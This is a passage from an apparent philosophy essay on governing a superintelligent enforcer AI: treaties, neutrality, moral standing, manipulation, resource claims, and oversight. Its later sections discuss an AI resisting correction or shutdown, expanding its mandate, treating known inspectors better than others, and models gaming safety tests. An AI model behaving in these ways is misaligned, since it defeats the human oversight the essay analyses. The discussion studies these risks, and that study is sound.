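Designers could also reject the comparison and let any court operate if its error rate was below a fixed limit, however much more accurate the machine was. They would be accepting some wrongful convictions that the machine would have avoided so that people could judge one another. Accuracy about the facts also settles only part of a case. A machine might establish with certainty that a woman disobeyed her husband, yet have no special authority on whether a court should punish her for it.

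### Founding an enforcer by treaty

Governments could create an enforcer by agreement instead of waiting for one to emerge. The joint American and Chinese project in the night-watchman essay would avoid some of the wrongs of a race, because neither country would have to submit to an AI that the other had built in secret. But a treaty would still wrong anyone it affected without their agreement, unless the enforcer treated them only as it would be entitled to without a treaty.

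Nozick did not base his state on an agreement because everyone would have to sign. Each person would do better to hold out, since an agreement among the others would serve its purpose without her. He also rejects the argument that even holdouts owe a scheme their cooperation if they enjoy its benefits. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns playing records and telling stories over it. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed the music, and after 138 days your turn comes. He thinks you owe them nothing, since you may never have thought the music worth a day of your time.

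A small country that enjoyed peace under a treaty it hadn't signed could say the same. The enforcer would still be entitled to stop it from releasing a virus, because that would endanger other people. But the enforcer would need another justification for enforcing rules that don't protect others from danger, such as its limits on claims to space.

The essay's objections to its imaginary treaty of 1700 also apply to a treaty that founds an enforcer. Most of the people it would govern have not been born, and the negotiators would know very little about life under a superintelligence. The major powers would control any amendments. The essay suggests the watchman could settle unclear cases by working out a fair bargain between the world's powers "in proportion to how much power they have", which would give little weight to Bolivia and none to a religious colony there.

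The essay presents the US Constitution as an encouraging precedent, because its framers compromised even over the slave trade when all the states wanted a union. Their compromise kept Congress from banning the trade before 1808, and the people whom slave ships carried to America in the meantime had no delegates at the convention. An exception for Taiwan would have the same defect, because two great powers would be bargaining away the safety of about 23 million people. Under the essay's alternative of two watchmen, a Chinese system would oversee the United States and its allies, while an American one would oversee the rest of the world, whose governments might also have had no part in the deal.

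Rothbard adds that even a unanimous agreement couldn't bind the signatories' descendants, because nobody can surrender another person's rights. The founders could partly answer this objection by letting new states and self-governing communities join as voting members, and by making the treaty lapse unless each generation renewed it. The great powers would then have to accept that a later generation might retire their enforcer, and a treaty that could lapse would protect them less against the war they signed it to prevent.

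## Can the enforcer be neutral between ways of life?

An enforcer that came to power without wronging anyone would still have to choose which rules to enforce. People who opt out of an order based on idealized values gain little if their protector imposes values of its own. The usual answer is that the enforcer should be neutral, favouring no way of life over another. Philosophers have long debated whether a state can do this.

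### What neutrality could mean

The American philosopher John Rawls separates two kinds of neutrality. A state has neutrality of aim if it doesn't set out to favour any way of life, and neutrality of effect if it doesn't make any way of life harder to live. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), Rawls argues that no state can achieve neutrality of effect, because any basic rules influence which beliefs gain followers. He imagines a religion that can survive only if it controls the government and suppresses its rivals. Under freedom of worship it would die out, even if no official meant to harm it.

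Most defenders of neutrality therefore do not require the state's actions to have neutral effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Some critics reply that requiring only neutral reasons is still biased towards individualists, who need less support from the people around them. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, answers that these critics misread liberal theory. A neutral state limits the reasons officials may act on but leaves people free to build a shared life in their own associations. His answer works better for an archipelago than for an ordinary country, since a community in an archipelago can provide its members with a whole social world.

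A rule can also be neutral when the reason for it isn't. Charles Larmore criticizes John Stuart Mill on this point, because Mill defended freedom for every way of life on the ground that individuality is valuable. Gerald Gaus discusses the charge in *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* and describes the alleged fault as first-level neutrality without second-level neutrality. Mill's argument gives people who don't value individuality no reason to accept his rules, even if they like them. The archipelago's defenders have the same problem. Kukathas bases the right to leave on conscience and Nozick bases it on individual rights, but many communities care about neither.

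Good reasons may not make an enforcer neutral either. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, imagines legislators who have no idea whether the majority's religion is true but make it official to strengthen loyalty to the state. Their aim isn't religious, but the policy plainly favours one religion. Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to help or hinder different ways of life equally. An enforcer that heard disputes only in English or Chinese to save money would fail his test, even if it had no wish to harm Welsh speakers. A superintelligence could easily meet this demand by working in every language, so some of the unfairness of real governments comes from their limited means.

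The Israeli philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that a liberal state should be neutral. Wall, his former student, explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz thought the state has a duty to promote good lives. One of Raz's reasons was that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*). Voluntary communities partly address this worry, because each can support its own music, schools and form of marriage. But Raz also thought that some ways of life are worthless and demeaning, and that governments should try to end them. Someone who agrees with him would think that an enforcer takes the wrong side when it leaves such communities alone.

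Steven Wall has proposed a compromise in which the state is neutral only between ideals that reason can't rank. This leaves human governments a lot of room for neutrality, because people can rank few ideals with confidence. It would leave less room under a superintelligence that could rank more of them. An enforcer that could rank every ideal wouldn't be neutral between any, and its society would be hard to tell from an idealized-value order.

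### Nozick's defence of unequal burdens

Nozick gives the most direct defence of a neutral enforcer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A minimal state protects property, which suits owners better than people who would like to seize it. He compares this with a ban on rape. If only men were potential rapists, the ban would burden some men and benefit women, but it would be absurd for potential rapists to call it sexist. The ban is justified whoever benefits, because everyone has a right to control their own body. Nozick concludes that unequal effects don't make a rule non-neutral if people adopted it for the reasons that justify it, and not to produce the unequal benefits.

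He is right about rape, but only because the ban on it is independently justified. A theocrat could defend a ban on blasphemy the same way, saying that it burdens blasphemers more than believers but that God's honour justifies it independently. Anyone who believes in a rule can call it neutral in Nozick's sense. He concedes as much when he says that calling a rule non-neutral presupposes that it is unfair, so his defence depends on whether the minimal state's rules are justified.

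He also leaves unresolved the case where a rule is justified but people keep it because it benefits them. The night-watchman essay's ban on rival superintelligences might be such a rule. It could be a sound precaution against catastrophe that the United States and China support mainly because it protects their lead.

### Who has standing

A framework that protects everyone must specify who counts as "everyone". Suppose most members of a Catholic colony regard abortion as murder, and a neighbouring town provides it on request. If the framework gives fetuses the same standing as other people, the enforcer must stop abortions in the town, as it would stop the killing of adults. If it gives them no standing, the enforcer must stop the colonists from raiding the town's clinic to prevent abortions.

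If the enforcer lets each community decide whether to allow abortion, it has concluded that fetuses aren't among the people it exists to protect, since it wouldn't let a town decide whether killing its adult residents was murder. The same problem arises when a pregnant woman wants to leave the colony to have an abortion. The elders may say that two members are leaving and that one of them is being carried to her death. To guarantee the woman's right to leave, the enforcer has to reject the elders' belief about the fetus.

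Animals raise a version of the problem on a much larger scale. Nozick thought that people shouldn't eat meat for the small extra pleasure it gives them, and his notes quote Jeremy Bentham's view that the question about animals is whether they can suffer. But his protection agency has human clients, and animals can't buy its protection. An enforcer that gave animals standing would close factory farms everywhere and might end herding cultures thousands of years old, while one that gave them none would let a colony treat billions of animals however it liked. Unlike dissatisfied colonists, the animals could never ask to leave.

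Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a digital mind is conscious. Imagine a mining colony that runs a million software workers and copies, pauses and deletes them as needed. If the workers are conscious, this is slavery and mass killing, but if they aren't, an enforcer that freed them would be confiscating machinery and ruining the miners. The enforcer can't avoid this choice by acting cautiously, because restricting the miners would cost them money for no reason if the workers feel nothing, and delaying would let the abuse continue if they do. Yudkowsky's Sysop forbids the abuse of conscious beings, which assumes that the AI can recognise them.

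Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that this kind of decision comes before any question of values. An AI system needs categories for what exists, what counts as a harm and what counts as evidence. Its designer can consult people of every persuasion about how it should behave after fixing categories that many of them reject. He calls the result ontological flattening. His examples are urban, such as models that reduce a street to a score for "safety" or "inclusion", but far more is at stake in a category like "person". If an enforcer asked every community how it should treat persons, but had already excluded fetuses, pigs and software, it would have left out the harder question of who counts as a person.

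### When persuasion becomes force or fraud

People may agree that an enforcer should prevent force and fraud but disagree about what counts as either. If a man walks across a field and the farmer drags him off it, who used force first depends on who owns the field. Fraud seems clearer because it involves lying, but a very persuasive AI could manipulate people without lying.

In a hypothetical case, a religious colony's AI befriends Tomas, a lonely widower, and talks to him every night for six months. It never says anything false, but it knows from his letters which memories make him cry, and it mentions the colony's warm kitchen when he is most tired. He then moves to the colony and gives it his house. His daughter says the AI stole him, but Tomas says he has never been happier.

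If only false statements count as fraud, the enforcer has no reason to interfere. The communities with the best persuaders would then grow at the expense of the others, and people would end up where the most skilful AI steered them. Ramsahoye describes ways this could happen, including propaganda designed around each person's psychological weaknesses and nudges so gradual that people think the change was their own idea.

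A stricter rule would forbid influence that bypasses a person's reason. But monks chant through the night and fast, revivalist preachers use music and the emotion of the crowd, and families tell children stories before they can judge them. An enforcer with a demanding idea of reason would restrict all these communities but not a community of philosophers. A rule against influence that works too well would restrict sound arguments, since they can be very effective too. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. The AI relied mainly on facts and evidence, so a ban on very effective persuasion would have stopped it from correcting people's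 mistakes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two ideas of respect that correspond to this dispute. On the first, respecting people means engaging their ability to reason, so a government may promote an ideal if it gives them valid reasons. On the second, respecting people means respecting the convictions they have reasonably formed and that are part of who they are. Someone who accepts the first idea has no complaint if an enforcer argues with her until she changes her mind. Many people who opt out probably hold the second, because they expect a superintelligence to win every argument.

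A rule about the conditions of persuasion needs less theory. It could require the colony's AI to tell Tomas what it is and whom it works for, let him end the conversation for good, and wait some months before accepting his house. Nozick would reject the compulsory wait as paternalistic. The wait would also burden missionaries more than hermits, and it assumes that a decision is more a person's own when they make it slowly. But many traditions share that assumption, including monastic orders that make novices wait years before their final vows.

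### The first shares

An enforcer also needs to know who owns what, because what counts as force depends on property. For land on Earth it could start from existing titles, though these have a history of conquest. Nobody owns the asteroids, the other planets or most of the sunlight that could power computers, and whoever gets them first may keep them for a very long time.

Locke held that people acquire unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick sympathises with this view but shows that it leaves a lot unsettled. He asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars owns the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also asks why mixing what you own with what you don't should gain you anything. If he poured his can of tomato juice into the sea, would he own the sea, or would he have "foolishly dissipated" his juice?

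Nozick relies mainly on a condition he calls the Lockean proviso, rather than on labour. Under this condition, taking something must not leave others worse off. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes for the water. Someone who acquired a water hole honestly also loses the right to charge what he likes if all the others dry up. An island's owner may not push a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

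Whether a claim leaves others "worse off" depends on what their situation is compared with. Suppose a company's AI reaches an asteroid belt a year before anyone else's and claims all of it. Compared with the past, nobody else has lost anything, because nobody else was using the belt. Compared with what they would have had if they had arrived first, or if everyone had shared the belt, they have lost a great deal. Nozick uses a weak version of the condition, under which losing the chance to claim something doesn't count as a loss, and he admits that the baseline needs more investigation than he gives it. He adds that believers in common ownership also need a theory to explain why people living near a resource have more right to it than people far away.

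Equal shares look like the neutral choice, and Yudkowsky adopted them for digital minds in the Sysop Scenario. But the Earth's land, including its deserts and ice, comes to about 1.8 hectares for each person alive. A hundred people who pooled their shares would have less than two square kilometres. That is enough for a village with intensive gardens, whereas a hundred hunter-gatherers usually need several hundred square kilometres. Equal shares would make their way of life impossible without anyone having aimed at it. Other rules would favour other people:

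- **First come, first served** favours whoever has the fastest ships, which at the start means the company or country that built the enforcer.
- **An auction** favours people who are already rich, and those who value money.
- **Equal shares for each community** favour small communities, and they reward a large one for pretending to split up.
- **Shares according to need** require someone to decide whether a forager needs her forest more than a digital mind needs its computers.

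Designers could soften the choice by leaving much of space unclaimed, as the night watchman would by blocking early claims. But this would favor people who are content to wait over a person who wants to settle a distant planet before she dies.

### Who may create new minds

In a footnote, Nozick proposes a "genetic supermarket" in which biologists meet parents' individual specifications for their children "within certain moral limits", which he doesn't spell out. He likes that no central authority decides what future people will be like. He notes that if most parents want boys, the sexes will go out of balance. A government could require clinics to pair couples who want a boy with couples who want a girl, but he concedes that the balance would be harder to maintain in a purely libertarian system.

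The moral limits matter most for a community that wants to keep its members. Ramsahoye warns that rulers could one day manufacture members whose values fit the community, so that nobody would ever want to leave. An enforcer that checked whether members were free to leave would find that they were. Suppose a colony's founders design their children to love hard farm work and feel uneasy among strangers. If parents may choose any traits they like, the right to leave is of no use to these children. Forbidding parents to design a child to be content with one way of life would require the enforcer to set a standard for how adventurous or obedient a child ought to be. The enforcer would also need a reason for treating genes differently from upbringing, which shapes the same feelings.

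An enforcer could try to make designed children vary as widely as children conceived in the ordinary way, which would preserve dissenters in every community. But this would treat the present range of human temperaments as the right one, and a colony of pacifists who wanted children incapable of cruelty would reasonably ask the enforcer to justify that.

Digital minds could also multiply very quickly. A community of 1,000 that doubled every week would outnumber all living humans within 24 weeks. If every mind got an equal share of resources or an equal vote, a monastery of fifty would soon have almost none of either. Basing shares on the population at a fixed date would protect the monks, but minds created later would be poor through no fault of their own. Yudkowsky's rule that creators must provide for each new mind addresses both problems, but then only those who own enough could have descendants.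 This would be hardest on religions that regard having children as a duty, especially on their poor families.

### When abuse justifies entry

Even an enforcer that respects a community's borders may have to decide when to cross them. Suppose the adult members of a brotherhood have all agreed to be whipped for their sins. One man begs them to stop during his punishment, then thanks them the next morning. If his original agreement counts, nobody has wronged him. If his words at the time count, the enforcer should have stopped the whipping. If his settled judgement afterwards counts, the enforcer should not have intervened, but its reason would be what he would think later, and opt-outs are supposed to end that kind of reasoning. Following his current values doesn't resolve this, because they changed twice in a day. An enforcer that always obeyed his present words would protect him better,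 but it would make any binding discipline impossible.

British rule in Bengal shows how an outside power can go wrong by looking only at consent. Some Hindu widows burned to death on their husbands' funeral pyres, a practice known as sati. From 1813 the colonial government permitted it when the widow was willing and sent police to check that nobody had drugged or forced her. Recorded cases rose from 378 in 1815 to 839 in 1818. Better records may explain part of the increase, but critics thought the presence of officials made the practice look approved. A widow's consent also meant little if her in-laws would otherwise treat her as a burden for life. In 1829 the government banned sati, with the support of Hindu reformers such as Rammohan Roy. Orthodox Hindus protested and petitioned London to restore it.

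Few people today regret the ban on sati, and Ramsahoye counts its end among the benefits of contact between cultures. But the government that imposed the ban was also taxing and conquering India, and its record elsewhere gave Hindus good reason to distrust its moral judgement. A rule that allowed intervention whenever a powerful outsider found a practice intolerable would have allowed much of the rest of colonial policy.

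Ramsahoye would make non-interference depend on minimum liberal standards, above all that members can leave and newcomers can join, and he wants interventions to be non-violent and narrowly targeted. Most monasteries would fail the requirement to let newcomers join. Narrow targeting seems more promising. Governments often leave abusive communities alone because raids hurt the people they are meant to help, and a superintelligence might be able to stop one person from hitting another without frightening anyone else. But the harm raids do also lets people who disagree about morality agree on restraint. A liberal and a traditionalist can both oppose a clumsy raid, but if intervention had almost no side effects, they would have to settle whether the violence itself was wrong.

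An enforcer that could prevent almost anything could not claim that it was unable to intervene. A government that doesn't know what happens in a remote valley makes no judgment by failing to act, but a superintelligence that knew someone was being harmed and did nothing would have judged that the community's independence mattered more than the victim. Limiting what the superintelligence may observe would restore some ignorance, but somebody would have to decide what it may not observe.

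### Closed communities and open ones

Outside ideas, like armies, can destroy a community. If a language community of 10,000 loses 30 per cent of each generation to the wider world and its remaining families only replace themselves, it will have about 1,700 members after five generations, compared with about 7,700 if it loses 5 per cent. Its elders might reasonably think they had to block foreign entertainment for the community to survive.

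Ramsahoye describes communities by their cultural integrity, which is how well they pass on their way of life, and their permeability, which is how easily people and ideas cross their borders. He hopes for a world high in both. High permeability with low integrity lets one expansionist culture absorb the rest, while high integrity with low permeability produces sealed societies that nobody can leave. If both are low, cultures decay and nothing from outside can revive them.

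In a subsection of the article, Aaron Aggarwal explains why the good combination may be hard to reach. Closing borders and filtering information protect a culture from being absorbed, but they also trap its members, silence dissent and cut people off from ideas that might improve their morals. Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem, and it can arise without any tyrant intending it. If outsiders keep getting more persuasive, communities that would prefer to stay open may have to shut themselves in to survive.

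He argues that a safe middle depends on selective defences, and nobody knows whether those are possible. A selective filter would have to stop an AI designed to break up the community but let through a cousin's honest letter about life in the city. To build one, the enforcer would need to draw a line between persuasion and manipulation, which the case of Tomas shows is hard to do. Communities can't draw the line themselves either, because the elders may see the cousin's letter as more dangerous than the AI.

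One workable rule would let a colony block broadcasts and uninvited approaches from outside, but not a member's own questions to the outside world. Members who wanted quiet would be left undisturbed, and those with doubts could seek answers elsewhere. The rule does little for people who don't know what to ask, which is why defenders of effective exit add a duty to teach children about the alternatives. It would also be unacceptable to a community that considers curiosity itself a sin.

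The best degree of openness also depends on its purpose. Ramsahoye imagines a world in which every community is good and everyone already lives where they want to, but nobody can move, and he calls it only moderately good. He thinks it is a further loss if the variety simply persists, without any process of reflection that keeps the most morally advanced communities. A monk who believes his order found the truth in the eleventh century would see nothing missing. An enforcer that kept borders open for the sake of moral progress would be assuming that the monk is wrong.

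### Four ways to avoid choosing

Designers who don't want to make these judgements themselves could try to hand them to something more impersonal.

The most popular proposal for a neutral enforcer is to limit it to a short list of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later Nozick held that a society may compel people only to follow an "ethics of respect", a set of negative rights. Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, lets communities write the values that their AI systems follow, within a few "non-negotiable" meta-rules that include universal human rights, laws such as the European Union's data-protection regulation, the protection of minors and a commitment to ecological sustainability. Even this short list excludes a colony that wants to use up its island's forests in one generation, and it makes one region's privacy law binding on everybody. Mayer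 wants democratic processes to legitimise the rules, which would help with acceptance but leave outvoted communities under rules they reject.

Cutting the list further shifts the disagreement to what the remaining words mean. Even "Don't kill persons" leaves open whether fetuses, pigs and software are persons. Nozick didn't believe that any set of principles was so obvious, precise and complete that all people of good will would accept it and know what it required. He also thought that we often recognise exceptions only when we meet them. For these reasons he didn't expect politics to wither away.

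Even a treaty with real agreement behind it may not settle what an enforcer should do, because negotiators often agree on words that each side can read differently. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, forbids the "national appropriation" of space. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets American companies own what they mine from asteroids, and Luxembourg passed a similar one two years later. Both governments say that taking minerals isn't claiming territory, while critics say that allowing it makes the ban meaningless. An AI that enforced the treaty would have to choose one reading, and the negotiators' intentions wouldn't help if they had never agreed about mining.

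Courts already have to make such choices. In *Vo v. France* (2004), a doctor had ended a woman's pregnancy by mistake after confusing her with another patient of the same surname. The European Convention protects "everyone's" right to life, but the European Court of Human Rights held that it was neither desirable nor possible to decide in the abstract whether this included the unborn. It left the matter largely to each state and found by 14 votes to 3 that France had not broken the convention. This may be the wisest thing a court could do in a divided continent, but it also means that no European government has to treat a fetus as a person under the convention. Declining to answer therefore still has the effect of a decision, and people then argue about who appoints the judges.

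### A simulated panel

Unlike a treaty or a court, a superintelligence could simulate a thousand judges from every culture and tradition, let them deliberate for what felt to them like years, and give their verdict in a second. In the night-watchman essay, the AI may estimate what a panel would decide. Ramsahoye suggests a "moral parliament" of AI representatives, each modeling and arguing for one culture's values.

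Someone must first choose the thousand. One seat for each religion, one for each state, or seats in proportion to population would each give Hindus and Jains a different number of seats, and so produce different verdicts on animals. Someone must also choose how to combine the opinions. Mushkani describes a project in which 30 community organisations helped teach an image-generating model what good public spaces look like. Their 634 ideas became six criteria, and majority votes turned 37,710 comparisons between pictures into the model's training signal. The resulting model was more popular than the original, but raters often had no preference between the two models' pictures. Mushkani thinks such neutral answers may express doubts that a choice between two pictures can't record. A simulated vote would lose the same information about communities that reject the terms of a question.

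The most important decision is how much the simulated judges should know. Suppose they must decide whether the mining colony's software workers are persons. If the AI simulates the judges as they are today, perhaps 40 per cent will say yes, and many of them will have misunderstood how the workers function. If it first teaches them everything about minds and gives them time to think, perhaps 70 per cent will say yes. The uninformed verdict is hardly worth enforcing, but the informed one expresses people's idealized values, and dissenters left home to avoid having those imposed on them.

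The panel would still decide much less than the AI in Yudkowsky's scheme, because it would rule only on the terms between communities and leave each to choose how to live. But questions of standing and abuse also concern what happens inside communities, so even a panel with a narrow list of topics could rule that the colonists' farms are prisons.

Living judges, including some chosen by the dissenting communities, would avoid the objection. They could hear evidence that the AI prepared and reach their own verdicts. They would be slow and might make mistakes that the simulated panel would have avoided. They would also depend on an AI that could probably persuade them of almost anything, so the rules about Tomas's nightly conversations would have to apply in the courtroom. But the colonists could question the judges, and nobody would claim to speak for a wiser version of the colonists.

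### Less partisan without being neutral

Defenders of the framework can accept all this and still deny that it matters much, because an enforcer has to take sides on only a handful of questions, whereas an idealized-value order takes sides on nearly everything, from what children learn to which medicines people take.

Patten gives this reply a theoretical basis. He treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, one that people adopt for reasons that aren't themselves neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it values its friendship with Sweden. Similarly, a state may treat different ways of life equally because it believes that everyone should have a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. Patten acknowledges that this belief is controversial. It also explains why the state owes no neutral treatment to people whose way of life consists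 in denying others that opportunity. The state has a weighty reason to treat everyone else neutrally, but other important considerations can sometimes outweigh it.

This is the best case for an enforcer, and it makes the difference between the two orders one of degree. A devout family might disagree with an idealized-value order about schooling, medicine, work, marriage and burial. In its own colony, the family would decide all of these with its neighbours and might disagree with the enforcer only about the clinic in the next town.

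Counting disagreements can mislead, however. If the family believes that the clinic kills children, this one disagreement may outweigh all the others. The family now controls its own life, but the enforcer that protects its freedom also protects what it considers murder. Some people who want to leave an idealized-value order care mostly about how they live, and an enforcer can give them nearly everything they ask for. Others want to live in a world that doesn't permit certain wrongs. For them, an enforcer that doesn't share their view can't be much less partisan than the order was.

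The enforcer can accommodate even the family in some ways. It can exempt them from taxes for the clinic and from service in its guard, and let them take in any woman who comes to them for help. It can also say openly that it has ruled against them and why. If it called itself neutral, it would imply that they had nothing to object to.

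## What would keep the enforcer within its limits?

People who can accept the sides an enforcer takes still need assurance that it will go no further. That assurance is hardest to get when the default is an order based on idealized values and the framework is only a way to opt out, because the AI that runs the order also protects people's ability to leave it.

Suppose Leila wants to take her two children to a farming colony that uses no modern medicine. Someone has to decide whether she understands what she is giving up, whether the children may go with her, and how long she must wait. If the AI decides, it is judging its own case, because her request amounts to a complaint about how it governs. Any appeal goes to the same AI. Locke thought that people judge their own cases badly because they love themselves too much. An AI might have no self-love, but it would have an opinion about Leila,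 because its job is to work out what people would want if they knew more. If it predicts that a wiser Leila would stay, it will consider a two-year wait kind.

The AI could frustrate her like this without breaking a rule, much as German rulers who wanted large populations paid lip service to their subjects' right to leave. Where the framework is the whole political order, the enforcer has no society of its own to defend, so it is closer to impartial. But it would still rule on complaints about its own conduct.

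### A doorkeeper who lets everyone through

Even if the AI does none of this and lets everyone leave who asks, the political philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) gives a reason to think they would still be unfree. Berlin compared a free choice to a row of open doors. Pettit adds that open doors aren't enough if a doorkeeper could shut them at will, since anyone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper allows it. He defines freedom as non-domination, not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one.

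The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example, in which a well-meaning master mostly leaves his slaves alone, although the law would let him whip them for fun. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, these slaves have a good deal of it, a conclusion some people find impossible to believe.

The AI could also hinder people from leaving in less obvious ways than blocking their exit. Pettit counts penalizing an option, or misleading someone about it, as a hindrance. The AI could make Leila give up her savings if she left, or show her an accurate but deliberately selective film about infant deaths in farming colonies.

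In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. On this theory, power over people is compatible with their freedom only if it has to follow their interests as they see them, and if they can effectively contest its decisions. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. They couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so Sparrow concludes that even a friendly one would dominate them, as a kind owner dominates a pet. He takes this as a strong reason to stop research that might produce superintelligence. An opt-out doesn't remove the problem, because Leila's colony would govern itself only for as long as the AI let it.

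Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that the same argument would show that we shouldn't want God to exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. He also imagines a future in which people corrupted by luxury decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to let them, whereas one that dominated them could stop the attack. Parents dominate their children too, and few people would want to take that power away entirely. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to interfere for the right reasons.

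He is right that it would be a mistake to want nobody ever to have such power. But this doesn't help Leila much, because she is leaving over a disagreement with the AI about what the right reasons are. His argument works better for an enforcer whose reasons are few and public, such as preventing a massacre, because people who agree about little else can check whether one of those reasons applied.

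### A ruler that couldn't do otherwise

Defenders of an enforcer can reply that if the AI's design made it unable to stop Leila from leaving, she wouldn't depend on its goodwill. Sparrow accepts that a true impossibility would preserve her freedom. But he thinks the AI would have to be incapable of wanting to harm people, and that never wanting to isn't enough if it could harm them whenever it did.

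Sparrow wonders whether a being with such limits on its desires would still be an agent. Luck answers that you are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet you are still an agent. A dissenter doesn't need to settle this question, because an enforcer that wasn't an agent would serve her just as well.

Sparrow has two more practical worries. Engineers may be unable to impose such limits on a superintelligence, and an AI with fixed motives would go on serving a fixed idea of people's interests even after people had changed their minds about what those interests were. Fixing only one motive, never to stop anyone from leaving, would reduce the second problem. But a rule without exceptions would let a man with an engineered virus travel to a crowded colony. An exception for epidemics would give the AI discretion again, because it would decide what counts as an epidemic. Soviet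 officials used an exception of this kind when they refused to let people emigrate on the grounds that those people knew state secrets.

Whether the enforcer stays within its limits also depends on who can change its design. If engineers can retrain the AI, they are the doorkeepers. If nobody can retrain it, nobody can use it to dominate Leila, but its faults can't be repaired.

Leila might not be able to tell which kind of AI she had. Pettit contrasts people who happen to escape interference because the powerful like them with people who are more or less invulnerable to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human power to override AI, uses this distinction to argue that good behaviour by the powerful can't show which group you belong to. If the AI had let all 10,000 applicants leave over fifty years, that record would fit both an AI that couldn't refuse and one that hadn't yet wished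 to. The paper also raises the reverse problem that people who could veto the AI at any time, for any reason, would have arbitrary power over it, which would be an injustice if the AI were the sort of being that domination can wrong.

### Could human institutions oversee it?

Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines a superintelligence under about as many legal restraints as a cautious designer could want. It has one defined job, such as checking that states keep a treaty. Human governments keep every power they haven't handed over, they may suspend or replace the AI, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job. He applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research. The AI fails four of them for reasons that would remain however it was implemented, while technical progress might solve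 its problems with accountability and correction.

| Test | Rost's finding | What a solution would need |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy:** can citizens assess its reasons? | Fails, because its reasoning may be beyond human understanding | New political theory |
| **Non-domination:** can people contest its decisions? | Fails, because the gap in ability itself gives it uncontrolled power | New political theory |
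| **Subsidiarity:** does it do only what lower levels can't? | Fails, because it does nearly everything better and its role keeps growing | Better institutions |
| **Resilience:** can the system survive its failure? | Fails, because everything depends on one AI | Better institutions |
| **Accountability:** must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Unsolved, because overseers may not understand the explanation | Technical progress |
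| **Corrigibility:** can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, because it might be able to resist | Technical progress, though this is open to dispute |

Rost traces the failures to political theory's assumption, which it never needed to state, that rulers and ruled have roughly the same kind of mind. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target, and appoint someone else. With a superintelligence, all of these checks fail together if the overseers can't judge its work independently. Three independent checks that each miss an abuse 20 per cent of the time will all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time, but if they all rely on the same overseers' limited understanding, they could all miss it 20 per cent of the time.

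Rost also explains how a narrow mandate grows. Governments see the AI do one job well and hand over others, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis it acts beyond its powers, succeeds, and gets approval afterwards. Its job also overlaps with others, and an AI that sees every connection has grounds for extending its work into each of them. In an archipelago, small communities might ask the AI that protects their right to leave to run their courts, then their hospitals. Each request would be voluntary, but after a century the communities might be living under much the same AI government that their founders had left.

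It is unclear why an AI that could resist correction would accept it. Rost considers an AI that values accepting limits, but this assumes that someone has already aligned it. He also considers limits that no intelligence could get around, but nobody has demonstrated any. An AI too weak to resist wouldn't be a superintelligence. He leaves open the more hopeful possibility that the AI might work out for itself that it governs better when people trust it, but this would restrain it only while trust was useful to it.

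A critic could say the result was settled in advance. The tests come from democratic and republican theory, which value reasons that people can understand, and Rost applies them to something that by definition outthinks everyone. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so not everything fails them. This is true, but the failures on legitimacy and non-domination still follow almost directly from how he defines the case.

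His findings are less discouraging for a guardian of exits than for an AI that governs. He suggests limiting a superintelligence to areas where people can judge it by results, and it is easier to judge whether people got out than whether an economy is well run. Colonies could send a volunteer into the order each month to ask to leave, and record how long leaving took. But the AI might recognise the volunteers and treat them better than everyone else, and the records would miss people it had persuaded not to ask.

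### What the proposed restraints would do

#### A published remit that rivals verify

The joint project in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* depends on a published list of duties and on inspections that rule out secret loyalties. The author would accept about half the ideal level of assurance, with each side mostly trusting the process.

Evaluators can't give strong assurance even about present AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and that many of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human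 control, and that training may have taught models to game the tests. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the developer Anthropic's own account of this risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they used only the company's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. Rival powers checking an enforcer would need much better access.

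The watchman would also have to keep improving itself, so inspectors would need to examine every new version, each harder to understand than the last. Publishing the remit has a drawback too, because it shows everyone where the limits are. Forethought warns that if the code is too short, rogue actors will find ways around its wording.

Rival powers would look hardest for signs that the enforcer is loyal to one of the others. None of them has much reason to check whether Leila waited two years. The inspectors who would care about that are people who have already left a community.

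#### Amendment by consensus

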